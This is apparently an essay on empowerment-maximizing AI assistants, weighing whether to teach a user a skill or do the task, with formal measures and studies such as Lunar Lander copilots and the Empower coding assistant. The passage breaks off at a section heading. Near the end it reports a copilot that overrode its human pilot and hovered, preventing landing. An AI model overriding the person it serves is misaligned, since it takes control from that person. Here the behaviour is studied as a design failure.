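# Teaching Skills or Doing Tasks: The Choice Facing an AI That Maximizes Human Empowerment

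## What an empowerment-maximizing assistant is, and where skill enters

An empowerment-maximizing assistant is an AI system designed to increase what a person can bring about, without first being told what the person wants. More familiar assistants instead infer a person's goal and then help with it. Empowerment is a measure of control from information theory, the mathematics of how much one signal can reveal about another.

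Suppose a biologist needs a program to sort her laboratory's measurements but has never learned to program well. Her assistant can write the program in a minute or spend the afternoon teaching her to write it. Writing it for her gets the measurements sorted today. Teaching her takes an afternoon and probably produces a clumsier program, but next month she may be able to write another one without help. Both choices increase what she can bring about, and an instruction to increase her power does not by itself settle which one the assistant should make.

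### The trouble with guessing goals

Researchers often formalize assistance as an "assistance game", in which a person and a machine work towards a shared reward that only the person knows. The machine infers the goal from what the person does and helps with it. *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways this can fail. The machine's model of the person can be wrong, because people do not always act in the roughly rational way the model assumes, or the machine's list of candidate goals can leave out the real one.

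One experiment compared the two kinds of help on a small simulated grid. Four heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person at the center, and an agent that did not know where the person was heading could push the blocks around. When the agent inferred the goal from a correct list of two candidates, the person reached it in all 100 trials, in 2.57 steps on average. The success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the short list, and to 50% when the agent treated every square as a possible goal. An agent that ignored goals and maximized the number of places the person could reach succeeded every time, though the person needed 4.8 steps. In the failed trials, the agent misjudged the destination and pushed a block onto it. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the agent no further evidence about the goal. The percentages from such a small grid are a poor guide to success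 rates elsewhere, but the experiment shows that maximizing the places a person can reach can work without knowing the goal, though it tends to be slower than help that fits the right one.

A similar failure happens in programming. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) describes a coding assistant that suggests a large block of code. The user accepts it, then has to spend time fixing the one part based on a wrong assumption. Asking the user what she meant would help, but every question interrupts her.

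Some researchers also favor empowerment as an objective because people may not know their own goals, may pursue them badly, and may change them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore design a system that neither knows nor forms beliefs about anyone's actual goals, and considers only which of many possible goals a person could attain. They also worry that automated decision making will gradually disempower people, which would make human power worth protecting directly.

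Empowerment is a stand-in for what people value, and a poor one when they value a commitment that limits their options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis, et al., 2024) gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family then has fewer options for travel, but nobody would want an assistant to obstruct the decision for that reason.

### Empowerment in bits

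The formal measure is older than its use in assistants. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, looked for a single quantity that any organism or robot could usefully increase, whatever its circumstances. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. A similar idea had already improved play in the board game Othello, where having more available moves is an advantage, other things being equal.

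Counting available actions is too crude, however. Two different actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues got around this by treating the agent's situation as a communication channel. The agent "sends" a sequence of actions into the world and "receives", some steps later, whatever its sensors then register. If the later reading reveals a great deal about which actions the agent took, the actions made a difference. Information theory already had a name for the most that a channel can carry, its channel capacity, and empowerment is that capacity:

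$$\mathfrak{E}_t = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n ; S_{t+n})$$

In this formula, $A_t^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions beginning at time $t$, and $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading $n$ steps later. $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that the reading reveals about the actions. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over action sequences, so the result describes what the agent could do, not what it will do.

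Suppose the biologist has eight courses of action, and each always leads to a different working program. Someone who saw the program would know which course she took. Identifying one possibility among eight takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, so her empowerment is 3 bits. If two of the courses led to the same program, there would be only seven distinct outcomes, and her empowerment would drop to about 2.8 bits. If all eight led to the same program, or if chance alone picked the program, it would be zero.

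*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), an introduction to the subject, describes empowerment as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world". Unreliable results add noise, which lowers the capacity, and an effect the agent never perceives does not count. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a person who can make a particular neuron in her own brain fire. If she never perceives any result, the neuron adds nothing to her empowerment, even though a neurosurgeon might notice it firing. Work on assistants mostly drops the requirement that the agent perceive the effect, and asks how far the person's actions influence later states of the world.

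Under this definition, only outcomes that vary with the person's own actions count, even when the assistant does the work. An assistant that writes whichever of the eight programs the biologist asks for gives her 3 bits, because her request determines the result. If it instead writes the program it rates best whatever she says, it gives her zero, however good the program is. Du and colleagues give the physical example of a person facing a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot can clear a path, which leaves the person as the main actor, or it can pick the person up and carry them. Du and colleagues also say that the line between assisting people and solving tasks for them has no clear definition, and that either kind of help may suit a given context.

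### The main methods

Du and colleagues add an estimate of the person's empowerment to the score that a learning agent maximizes, and tested a simplified version with real people steering a simulated lunar lander. Myers and colleagues replace the maximum in the formula with "effective empowerment", the influence a person's actions have when she behaves as she currently does. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this quantity gives a lower bound on the person's average reward when taken over a long enough future. Ellis and colleagues, whose group overlaps heavily with that of Myers, apply the idea to language models with a coding assistant that completes predictable text and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make.

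Heitzig and Potham replace channel capacity with what can be called goal-attainment power, which measures how many possible goals a person can attain and how reliably. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) presents an early version of their objective and a learning experiment in a gridworld, and the 2026 paper derives a revised version from a list of axioms. In the simplest case, channel capacity and goal-attainment power agree. A person who can choose among $k$ goals and attain any of them with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, so eight goals again give 3 bits. The two measures differ when people make mistakes, which is how skill first enters the objective.

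### Where skill enters

The biologist and an experienced programmer with identical keyboards can press the same keys, and some sequence of keystrokes produces each of the eight programs. The formula takes its maximum over all sequences, so it assigns both people 3 bits, even though the biologist might not find any of those sequences in a year of typing. Heitzig and Potham make the general point that empowerment as channel capacity corresponds to a fully rational actor. Such an actor always finds the right action, so it has no need to learn skills.

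There are several ways to repair this. One is to describe actions as attempts, such as "try to write the fourth program", and to let skill decide how often an attempt succeeds. Suppose the programmer always ends up with the program she intends, while the biologist does so half the time and otherwise ends up with one of the other seven, each equally likely. The programmer keeps her 3 bits. The biologist's capacity works out at

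$$3 - 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 7 \approx 0.6 \text{ bits},$$

where the 1 is the uncertainty about whether the attempt succeeded and the last term is the uncertainty about which wrong program came out when it failed. Halving her reliability takes away four fifths of her measured power. Another repair is effective empowerment, which looks at how the person behaves now and so reflects her present competence, good or bad. Heitzig and Potham's repair is an explicit model of imperfect choice, in which a person with a given goal picks the right action more often than the wrong ones but does not always pick it. Under any of the three, the same computer, language and library of code give a skilled person more reachable outcomes than an unskilled one.

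So the measure can reflect a person's skill, but an assistant has a reason to build that skill only if the designers let the assistant's behavior change it.

Klyubin and colleagues observed in 2005 that an agent can raise its own empowerment in two ways. It can move to a part of the world where its actions have more distinct effects, or it can modify its own sensors and actuators. Their experiments tested the second way, searching for the sensor layout that suits a given way of moving and for the way of moving that suits a given sensor layout. They also remark that knowing the state of the channel, meaning the circumstances on which an action's effects depend, can raise the channel's capacity. Knowledge can therefore add to power even when the world and the body stay the same. An assistant that clears the hallway or writes the program uses the first way, and one that teaches uses the second,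 since teaching changes the person.

Most assistance methods so far allow only the first. In the grid experiment, the agent's model assumes that the person can step into any free neighboring square and treats her moves as part of the rules by which the world changes. The agent can move blocks but cannot make her a better walker. Myers and colleagues tested their method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated human trained to imitate recorded behavior. The assistant cannot teach this partner to cook. Treating skill as fixed is reasonable for a block-pushing puzzle, but with the biologist it settles in advance whether to teach her or write the program for her. If her programming ability cannot change, a lesson takes an afternoon and does nothing for her, while writing the program helps her. An assistant trained on such a model would write her programs every time, even if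 each one left her a worse programmer.

The remedy is to make skill part of the state, the description of the situation that the assistant's actions can alter. The state then includes both the condition of the world and the condition of the person. The model also needs a rule for how the person's condition changes, for instance that her success rate rises a little whenever she attempts a program herself and falls a little whenever she goes a long time without attempting one. With such a rule, writing the program for her can reduce her later power, and teaching her can increase it. The size of each effect depends on the numbers in the rule, which only evidence about real people can supply.

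Heitzig and Potham leave the most room for this. In their model, human behavior depends on the state, which the robot's past behavior has helped to shape. In an appendix, they suggest letting a person's degree of rationality vary from state to state, which would give the robot an incentive to steer towards states where people choose well. They expect a system built on their objective to end up "teaching humans useful skills", among other things. They have proofs for some behaviors, but they offer this one as an intuition. Proving it would require a rule for how skill grows or fades, which they do not give.

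### Assisted power, unassisted competence and the ways to lose skill

*Assisted power* is what a person can bring about while the AI is helping, and *unassisted competence* is what the same person can do when the AI is absent. If the biologist can reliably write two of the eight programs alone, her competence is 1 bit. An assistant that writes any of the eight on request gives her 3 bits of assisted power, but her competence is still 1 bit. If some weeks of lessons then enable her to write four programs alone, her competence rises to 2 bits but her assisted power stays at 3, so the lessons make no difference on days when the assistant is there.

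The figures are slightly too simple, since assisted power can depend on competence. Somebody who cannot read code may ask for the wrong program, or not notice that the one she gets is broken. The problem has already come up in medicine. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), an essay on the training of doctors, relays the case of a second-year resident whose AI-generated clinical note was flawless in structure and detail, but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it when asked.

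The resident engaged in *cognitive offloading*, the use of an outside aid to reduce one's own mental work. Using a shopping list or a calculator is also cognitive offloading. The term doesn't imply harm; someone may offload a task for years and lose nothing she cares about. When there is harm, it takes one of two main forms. *Skill atrophy*, or deskilling, is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. *Failure to acquire a skill* means never learning it because the AI did the work that would have taught it; Tsim and colleagues call this never-skilling. They add a third form, mis-skilling, in which a learner acquires a flawed skill and believes it is sound.

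Atrophy and failure to acquire a skill call for different evidence and threaten different people. To detect atrophy, a researcher has to measure the same people before and after a period of AI use. To detect a failure to acquire, the researcher has to compare AI users with similar learners who did the work themselves, since the AI users had no skill to measure beforehand. A programmer with twenty years' experience who hands her coding to an assistant risks atrophy, and her skill would probably decline a lot before anyone noticed. The biologist has little programming skill to lose, but she risks never gaining the skill she would otherwise have learned.

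### Horizon and availability

The *horizon* is how far into the future the objective counts power, and designers set it with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Power one step ahead counts $\gamma$ times as much as power now, power two steps ahead $\gamma^2$ times as much, and so on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, power ten steps ahead has a weight of about 0.35; with $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight is about 0.90. At $\gamma = 0$, only present power counts. Ellis and colleagues use this setting for their coding assistant, so the objective doesn't include any effect on what the programmer can do next month.

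The length of time that a given $\gamma$ covers depends on how long a step is. The horizon is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a horizon of about a hundred steps. If a step is a keystroke, that is a line or two of code. If a step is a week, it is nearly two years, which is long enough to learn to program.

*Availability* is whether the AI will still be there later. A person may lose access to an assistant because its maker withdraws it, the subscription lapses, or she enters a room where she may not use it. A simple model assigns a fixed chance $\delta$ per time step that the assistant becomes permanently unavailable. If $\delta$ is 1% a week, the chance that it is still there after a year is about 59%. Heitzig and Potham suggest such a rate as an optional addition to their objective, to discourage a system from making people depend too much on its presence. Omitting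 the rate is equivalent to setting it to zero, so the assistant plans as though it will always be available.

Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an animal with eyes that lives in permanent darkness. Maintaining its eyes takes resources, and in the dark they can't detect the effects of anything the animal does, so selection for empowerment will favor losing them. Similarly, a skill that a permanent and perfectly obedient assistant makes redundant takes effort to keep up and adds no empowerment. This conclusion holds only as long as the assistant remains available and perfectly obedient.

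The biologist's assistant can write the program, which raises her assisted power at once, or teach her to write it, which raises her unassisted competence but slows her work that afternoon. Which choice gives her more power across the whole period the objective counts depends on how likely the assistant is to be gone one day, and on how much skill people in her position gain from doing such work themselves or lose when an AI does it for them.

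## The case for doing the task

One view is that the biologist's assistant should simply write the program. A minute later she has her sorted measurements and can spend the afternoon on an experiment that only she knows how to design. She can also take on work that she couldn't have done that morning.

Help of this kind can make up for a weakness without removing it. Du and colleagues tested simulated pilots in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each pilot had a fault and flew with a "copilot", a learning agent that could override the pilot's controls. A pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully on 11.6% of its attempts when flying alone. Its success rate was 30.7% with a copilot rewarded in training for both landings and the pilot's empowerment, and 8.5% with one rewarded for landings alone. The pilot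 still chose wrong actions as often as before. For another pilot, which tended to repeat its previous action, either copilot roughly tripled the success rate, and the empowerment reward made no real difference.

Real workers gain from AI help too. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*, the plan for an experiment with college students, cites studies that found higher productivity in professional writing, customer support and consulting.

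Teaching takes time that the learner may never get back. Suppose the biologist needs four hours of lessons before she can write a program like this one in an hour, while the assistant can write it in a minute. Each program she then writes herself takes 59 minutes longer than asking would, so she never makes up the four hours while the assistant is there to ask. To be worth the time, her new skill has to help her in some other way, for instance by helping her notice when a program is wrong.

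The user also didn't ask for a lesson. To teach her, the assistant has to decide which skill is worth an afternoon of her time, which means guessing what she will want to do next month. Maximizing empowerment was supposed to make such guesses unnecessary. An afternoon of teaching also interrupts her for much longer than a clarifying question would. If she wants to learn programming, she can say so, and an assistant that does tasks on request can teach her.

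### Tools people cannot replace

The biologist already relies on a microscope she could not build and on statistical software whose code she has never read. Few people would say that this dependence makes her less powerful. People have worried about such dependence for a very long time. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates warns that writing could weaken memory and genuine understanding, and *How Humanity Has Always Feared Change* compares his warning with present concerns about AI. Writing probably weakened people's skill at memorizing somewhat, but hardly anyone would give it up to get that skill back.

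In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), the philosopher Andy Clark similarly argues that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", which incorporate resources from outside the body, and that recognizing this should change how people think about the threats and promises of AI. Clark and David Chalmers had earlier argued that a mind can extend beyond the brain. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* retells their main example. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has dementia, finds the address in the notebook where he records what he learns, and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory-storing neurons do for Inga, and therefore counts as part of his mind.

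If they are right, the difference between what a person can do with help and without it matters less than it seems to. Testing Otto's memory without his notebook would leave out part of Otto, and testing the biologist without her assistant might leave out part of her. But the example carries over only partly, because Otto learned the things in his notebook and chose to write them down, whereas an assistant's program contains choices that the biologist never made and may not know about.

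Other writers accept the comparison with earlier tools up to a point. Sternberg (2024), in *Do Not Worry That Generative AI May Compromise Human Creativity or Intelligence*, allows that it may hold for penmanship, spelling and arithmetic, where a machine frees people for things they consider more important. He thinks the loss of creative skills would be different and more lasting. *The extended hollowed mind* argues that offloading a procedure or the retrieval of a fact is often sensible, but that the comparison misleads when the machine takes over synthesis, argument and evaluation. *Outsourcing cognition* adds that notebooks and calculators needed the user's active participation, whereas generative AI can produce a whole essay without any thought from the user.

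Earlier tools also had drawbacks, and *Mindware* points to research on the negative effects of habitual GPS use. A defender of doing the task can accept this, since people who keep using GPS evidently think the convenience is worth it, if they know about these effects. The comparison with earlier tools is strongest for an assistant that takes over routine steps and leaves the reasoning to the person, and much weaker for one that turns a single sentence from the biologist into a finished program.

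### From influence to reward

The comparison with tools suggests that dependence can be a good bargain. It doesn't establish that increasing people's influence gets them more of what they want. Myers and colleagues prove a result of this kind in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, and they believe it is the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and maximizing reward. Their measure, effective empowerment, adds up the influence of a person's actions over time:

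$$\mathcal{E}_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, I(a_t^H ; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $a_t^H$ is the person's action at time $t$, $s_t$ is the state at that time, and $s^+$ is the state at some randomly chosen later moment. Besides discounting later steps, $\gamma$ sets how distant that moment tends to be. The theorem is

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}_\gamma$$

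where $\mathcal{J}_\gamma$ is the person's reward, averaged over the goals she might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks better actions over worse ones, and $e$ is about 2.718. Rearranged, the inequality puts a floor of $(e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma}$ under her average reward. If an assistant quadruples her effective empowerment, the floor doubles. Her actual reward may be far above the floor, so an assistant that gives her less influence can still, in a particular case, bring her more reward.

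The result depends on four assumptions:

- The person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world, so that no state is more likely than another to be what she wants. Other distributions need a correction term.
- Under some combination of the person's and the assistant's behavior, every state has a chance of occurring eventually.
- The person is "Boltzmann-rational". She chooses actions at random, but the probability of each action rises exponentially with the long-run reward it brings her, at a rate set by $\beta$.
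- The horizon is long, with $\gamma$ close enough to 1.

The proof relies on the fact that, over a long enough horizon, her influence on the future cannot exceed the information her actions carry about her goal. If every action served her equally well, she would choose at random, and her actions would carry no such information. Large measured influence therefore implies that her choices bring her substantial reward.

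In this model, a person adjusts her behavior to the assistant, so she will use a path that it clears. But her competence, $\beta$, is a constant. It doesn't rise when she practices or fall when the assistant does everything for her. The theorem therefore supports effective empowerment as an objective, but it gives no reason to prefer writing her program to teaching her.

Making skill part of the state would let lessons count toward empowerment, but the proof would cover fewer cases. The proof assumes that the distant future does not depend on the person's present state, so it would not apply to a skill she could lose for good.

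Myers and colleagues tested the objective with simulated people, not real ones. In one Overcooked kitchen, their assistant learned to wait for the cook to put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. The assistant did part of the work, but on the dish the cook had chosen. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored about 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random.

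### Writing the predictable part

Empower, Ellis and colleagues' method for training a coding assistant, sets $\gamma$ to 0. The theorem needs $\gamma$ near 1, so it does not cover Empower, and the case for the method rests on its experiments. The short horizon may also hurt performance. When Myers and colleagues tried a version of their own assistant that considered only the next step, it did far worse than one with $\gamma = 0.9$.

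The method turns finished programs into training examples:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point. The text before the cut stands for what the programmer has written so far.
2. Have a language model estimate how probable the actual continuation is, one token at a time (a token is a short piece of text, such as a word or a symbol). The model sees the text before the cut but not the problem that the program is meant to solve.
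3. Multiply the probabilities together as the continuation gets longer, and stop before the product falls to a chosen threshold.
4. Train the assistant to produce that stretch of text and no more.

In symbols, the method picks the longest continuation of $i$ tokens that satisfies

$$-\log \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta,$$

where $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut, $\hat\pi$ is the model's probability estimate, and $\eta$ sets the threshold, which as a probability is $2^{-\eta}$. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The running product is about 0.81 after three tokens, 0.24 after four and 0.07 after five. With $\eta = 0.32$ the threshold is about 0.80, so the training example ends after three tokens, just before the first real uncertainty. With $\eta = 4$ the threshold is one sixteenth, and the example includes all five.

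Ellis and colleagues justify the method with an inequality. The influence of the programmer's next token on the later text can be no greater than the token's entropy, which is how uncertain an observer is about the token before she types it. Predictable text has low entropy, so the programmer gives up little influence when the assistant writes it. But a token, such as a variable name, can be hard to predict and still matter little, so the method can leave trivial choices to the programmer along with important ones.

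For training data, Ellis and colleagues took 4,138 problems from the competitive programming site Codeforces and paired each with one attempted solution by Gemma-3-27B-it, a Google model, including attempts that failed. They then used Gemma as a simulated programmer on 554 new problems. It solved 17.6% of them with an Empower assistant built on a small Llama model, and 7.0% with the best alternative assistant built on the same Llama model.

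### The user study

Eighteen people then tried the assistant in a double-blind study. Each received one of two Python problems, either simulating a player who walks across a grid with lava squares or simulating a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They worked on that problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Empower, and the other was the same underlying model without the training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens.

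Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using Empower more than the other assistant, a result unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.015$). Eleven rated Empower's suggestions as more relevant, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.24$). Participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, and they deleted less of the text they accepted from Empower.

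The acceptance rates can give a misleading impression of how much Empower helped. It made about 208 suggestions per person, while the other assistant made about 333 that were nearly twice as long on average. Participants therefore accepted roughly 17 suggestions each from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. Empower mainly gave them less to read, with about 9,000 characters of suggestions instead of about 27,000. That helps someone trying to concentrate, and it fits the idea of an assistant that stays out of the way.

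Participants in the user study used a version with $\eta = 4$, because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it. This sets a threshold of one sixteenth, so the training text can include three choices between two equally likely alternatives before it stops. The assistant therefore left fewer decisions to the programmer than the description "completes the obvious" suggests.

The Empower study did not measure unaided skill afterwards. Participants spent their 25 minutes alone first, and by the last session they had been working on the same problem for up to 40 minutes, so even a faster finish would not have shown that they had learned anything general. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026), a simulator study of driving assistance with 60 people, did measure the change in what participants could do without help, so such measurements are feasible. The Empower study is evidence about which assistant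 people like to work with, but it can't settle whether either assistant made them better or worse programmers.

### Practice in the predictable work

A method that writes the predictable text may remove the work a beginner learns from. Writing the loop that reads measurements from a file is drudgery for an experienced programmer, but the biologist would learn what a loop does by writing it. Empower treats them alike because its threshold depends on what a language model can predict, and a model trained on large amounts of code can predict the loop whoever is typing.

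The method then leaves her the decisions, such as what to do with a missing measurement. But these decisions concern code she could not have written, and she may not notice that one is needed. The assistant preserves her influence over the program in the sense that the code changes with what she types, but it does little to ensure that she can use that influence well.

Someone who favors doing the task can reply that people often make good high-level choices without practicing the steps underneath. A scientist can interpret an average without adding up the column by hand. *The extended hollowed mind* also treats offloading procedures as often rational, and predictable code is largely procedure. The reply is convincing for experienced programmers, who learned the routine parts long ago and can still check them. It is less convincing for beginners, who may find only the routine parts simple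 enough to learn from. Experiments are needed to measure how much skill people lose or fail to gain. The participants in the Empower study could already attempt a Python problem on their own for 25 minutes, so the study offers little evidence about people like the biologist.

### Options that never close

An assistant that keeps a person's options open can also stop her from finishing a task. Du and colleagues encountered this problem when they moved from simulated pilots to human ones. Twenty people played 25 practice rounds of Lunar Lander and then 50 rounds with each of two copilots. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the copilot whose reward included empowerment and 17% of the time with the other. Participants said the empowerment copilot steadied the craft but somewhat reduced their control over its sideways movement.

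That result depended on giving empowerment a small weight. The copilot's reward combined a term for landing at the right place with an empowerment term, which Du and colleagues multiplied by a coefficient of 0.001. When they raised the coefficient too far, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, and in the worst cases it prevented landing.

The hovering results from how the study measured empowerment. At each moment, the program simulated ten random sequences of actions and calculated how widely the lander's final positions varied. A steady craft can move in many directions in the air but can hardly move once it lands, so every successful landing lowers the score, even though landing is the goal of the game. The study used practice rounds and alternated the order of the copilots to keep the players' own improvement from distorting the comparison. Like the Empower study, it did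 not test what people could do alone afterwards.

Du and colleagues rewarded the copilot for landing, but the reward did not specify where the pilot wanted to land. Without a term like this, an objective that counts only reachable outcomes gives an assistant no reason to help a person settle on one. Finishing a program likewise rules out the other programs the biologist might have written instead.

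Coding assistants have some protection against the hovering problem because the programmer can reject their suggestions and keep typing. Empower can only propose text, whereas the lander's copilot could override its pilot. An assistant that writes whole programs on request also avoids the problem, because it treats the request as a reason to finish. But it then relies on the biologist's stated goal, and the empowerment objective was designed to work without one.

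## The case for building the person's own skill

An assistant that writes programs on request serves the biologist well as long as she can reach it and can tell whether it gave her what she asked for, but either condition can fail. Supporters of building her skill think the assistant should put part of its effort into teaching her, even if today's program comes later or turns out clumsier. They give four reasons. She will need the skill when the assistant is unavailable, and she needs it to direct and check the assistant's work. A lost skill may also be slow to rebuild, and the tasks people hand over first are the ones beginners learn from.

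Bainbridge (1983) made much of this case in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about operators in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits who had once controlled a process by hand and now supervised a machine that did it. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates everything possible and leaves them the tasks nobody knows how to automate. They must watch the machine and take over when it fails. Her paper is a short review of other people's studies and reports no new experiment.

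### When the assistant is absent

An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with few actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argues that such skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may have become a novice again. When that operator has to take over from the machine, something has usually gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over suddenly doesn't have that time.

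The biologist's case is milder, since her measurements can wait until tomorrow if her assistant is down for an afternoon. Being able to work without it matters far more if the assistant disappears for good or the work is urgent.

Better AI weakens the argument further. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that decides how far to keep a worker involved in a task that an AI does better. Involvement lowers output now but builds skill for a later period, when the AI may fail. If workers cannot change jobs, the firm values their skill only as a fallback, so it has less reason to preserve that skill as failures become rarer. But in the model, workers learn best alongside a system that mostly works and occasionally fails, so the firm may involve them most when the AI is moderately reliable.

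Bainbridge drew nearly the opposite lesson. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators rarely get to practice. The two positions are compatible. When failures are rare, a skill is needed less often and is harder to maintain, and whether it is worth maintaining depends on the damage when nobody can step in. That damage is small for a late data file and very large for an aircraft. How often the assistant must be unavailable for a lesson to be worthwhile depends on $\delta$ and $\gamma$.

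It also depends on whose time horizon counts. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes Caosun and Aral's "augmentation trap," in which a worker ends up worse off over her lifetime than she would have been without AI. This happens when whoever decides how to use the AI plans less far ahead than the worker does, or when the firm ignores what her skill is worth to her. If the biologist's employer configures her assistant and mainly wants this quarter's results, the chosen $\gamma$ may suit the employer but leave her without a skill she would need in her next job.

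### Directing and checking the work

Skill can also add to the biologist's power while the assistant is present. Suppose it delivers the program she asked for 90% of the time, and otherwise one of the other seven, each equally likely. The calculation used earlier for an unreliable programmer gives her assisted power as

$$3 - 0.47 - 0.1\log_2 7 \approx 2.25 \text{ bits},$$

where 0.47 is the uncertainty about whether the assistant got it right. Now suppose she always recognizes a wrong program and asks once more, and the second attempt is as reliable as the first. She then gets the right program 99% of the time, and her assisted power is about 2.9 bits. Recognizing errors is worth roughly 0.6 bits to her on every day she uses the assistant. If the assistant is right 99% of the time to begin with, the same ability adds only about 0.1 bits, so this argument also loses force as AI improves,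 at least for tasks with a clear right answer.

Bainbridge doubted that people could do this checking. A plant installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its work. The computer weighs too many factors too quickly for a person to follow, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. She called this monitoring "an impossible task". People also can't watch attentively for rare events for more than about half an hour, and requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that if operators must check decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods they can follow, at a pace they can follow, even when better methods exist. For the biologist, that would mean a plainer and perhaps slower program.

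However, checking can be easier than doing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists code as easy to verify if suitable test cases exist. The biologist could sort ten measurements by hand and compare her results with the program's. She needs enough biology to recognize a correct result and enough knowledge of programs to think of odd cases, such as a missing value, but that is much less than she would need to write the program. The argument is therefore stronger for teaching her to test and read code than for teaching her to write it.

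People are also not sure of their ability to check. In the last of three surveys reported in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the rate of consulting AI for difficult problems had reached 74.0%. Participants' confidence in verifying the AI's help on complex problems was 59.1%, a little below their confidence in solving such problems themselves (63.6%). These figures measure confidence, which may not match how many errors people would catch. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate and left their confidence a poor guide to whether they were right.

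### Getting a lost skill back

If the biologist could always relearn programming in a weekend, losing the skill would hardly matter. Two mathematical models suggest why recovering it might be harder than that, at least for a whole group.

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, considers a population whose members do a task either with their own skill or with AI, and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Skill grows with practice and erodes with reliance on AI, so relying on AI gives a person more reason to keep relying on it. The population can settle into either widespread or limited AI use, and both states are stable. Two populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states, depending on whether the skilled people are the ones using AI. A temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of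 low prices, can push a population into widespread use that continues after prices rise again.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) finds that if people keep practicing while they work with AI, their skill has a higher floor, and that with enough practice the two stable states become one and the trap disappears. This favors an assistant that leaves some of the work to its user. But both results come from equations, and neither is an estimate of how many weeks a real programmer needs to get back to her old level.

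Tsim and colleagues regard atrophy, the loss of skill through lack of practice, as the easiest of the three skill failures to treat in individuals, at least in principle, because the remedy is to restore the practice that AI displaced. Mis-skilling is harder to treat because a person has to suppress the wrong habits before the right ones can settle. An assistant that teaches badly could therefore leave the biologist worse off than one that doesn't teach at all.

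Whether slow relearning is a problem depends on how much notice a person gets. An operator facing a fault that develops in minutes can't relearn anything in time. The biologist, told that her subscription ends in June, can start practicing in April. For her, slow relearning is still a drawback of letting the skill lapse, but it may be a modest one.

### The tasks beginners learn from

Automation can also keep beginners from acquiring a skill in the first place. Bainbridge held that people learn how a process behaves only by using what they know and seeing whether it works. In her view, operators who learn theory in a classroom without suitable exercises will probably not understand much of it, and will not remember much either. Former manual operators supervised the first automated plants, and she reported a concern that those plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations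 could not be expected to have.

Tomašev and colleagues describe the same danger for offices where AI agents do much of the work. Junior staff build expertise by repeating narrow tasks, and companies are likely to give those tasks to AI first. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a narrower version of this danger, in which a person always hands over the same kind of task first because doing so frees the most attention. Each choice is sensible, but the person still loses that one skill, and the paper offers no sure remedy.

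This argument may well be right, but it has less direct evidence than its popularity suggests. Tsim and colleagues found no direct evidence so far that AI has kept clinical trainees from acquiring a skill. They also repeat the example of surgeons who trained after laparoscopy (keyhole surgery) became standard, who were never taught to operate without it and don't need to. Supporting the argument therefore requires evidence that beginners will still want the ability a task builds, as well as evidence that they used to learn from it.

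Employers may not protect beginners even when they invest in skill. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm whose workers can't leave involves its least skilled workers the most, because they have the most to learn. Once workers can move between firms, the firm may focus on the more skilled ones, who care more about having a job that improves their skills.

### How an assistant can teach while it helps

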